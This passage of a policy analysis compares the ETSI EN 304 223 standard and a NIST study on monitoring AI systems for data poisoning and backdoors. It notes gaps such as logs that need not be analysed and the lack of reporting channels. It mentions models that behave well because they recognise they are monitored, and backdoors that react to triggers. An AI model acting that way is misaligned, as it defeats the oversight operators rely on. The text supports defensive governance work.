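ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) addresses poisoning more explicitly than Article 12. ETSI is a European standards organisation, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the document. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| What the standard covers | Strength | Use in a backdoor inquiry |
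|---|---|---|
| Logging system and user actions | Shall | Reconstructing what happened |
| Analysing logs for unexpected behaviour, including from data poisoning | Should | Finding triggered requests |
| Monitoring a model's internal states where this would help security | Should | Running activation monitors |
| Publishing hashes of model components supplied to others | Shall | Checking that a replay uses the right weights |
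| Keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts | Should | Ruling out an edited prompt, as in the Grok case |
| Recording the web address and collection date of public training data | Should | Tracing a poisoned page |

The standard requires operators to log actions but says only that they "should" analyse the logs, so an operator could meet every mandatory provision in the section on monitoring without reading them. It does not specify whether "user actions" include the full text of prompts. It recommends that developers document a retention time but does not set one. It also warns that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

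For a NIST study published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. One of the study's main findings was that trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools are lacking. One participant said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, or what to do when a monitor found an anomaly.

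ETSI's standard, published after the workshops, fills part of this gap, but it doesn't specify a detection method, an acceptable false-positive rate or a test that monitors must pass. An operator could follow it and still get far more false alerts than anyone could check.

Rao and colleagues also describe several barriers relevant to backdoors. Monitoring can itself expose private information, and logs are often scattered across systems that are hard to search together. The only barrier they list specifically under security is detecting deceptive behaviour. Their main concern there is models that behave well because they recognise they are being monitored, whereas an ordinary backdoor reacts to its trigger whether or not anyone is monitoring the model.

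The study collects experts' opinions and does not measure how common or serious each problem is. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, asks, among other open questions, whether monitoring should depend on a system's level of risk. The AI Act already bases logging duties on risk, but it classifies systems largely by their use. A coding assistant that can run commands on thousands of laptops may therefore have lighter logging duties than a program that ranks job applications.

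Poor information sharing may be the hardest of these barriers to overcome for open-weight models, because each operator sees only its own traffic. Rao and colleagues found no central body for reporting serious flaws, and participants were unsure where to report a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary software vulnerability. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. A company that had confirmed a backdoor could avoid much of this problem by publishing only the trigger and a hash of the affected weights. Other operators could then search their own logs, if they had kept them. But participants also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, which privacy safeguards do not change.
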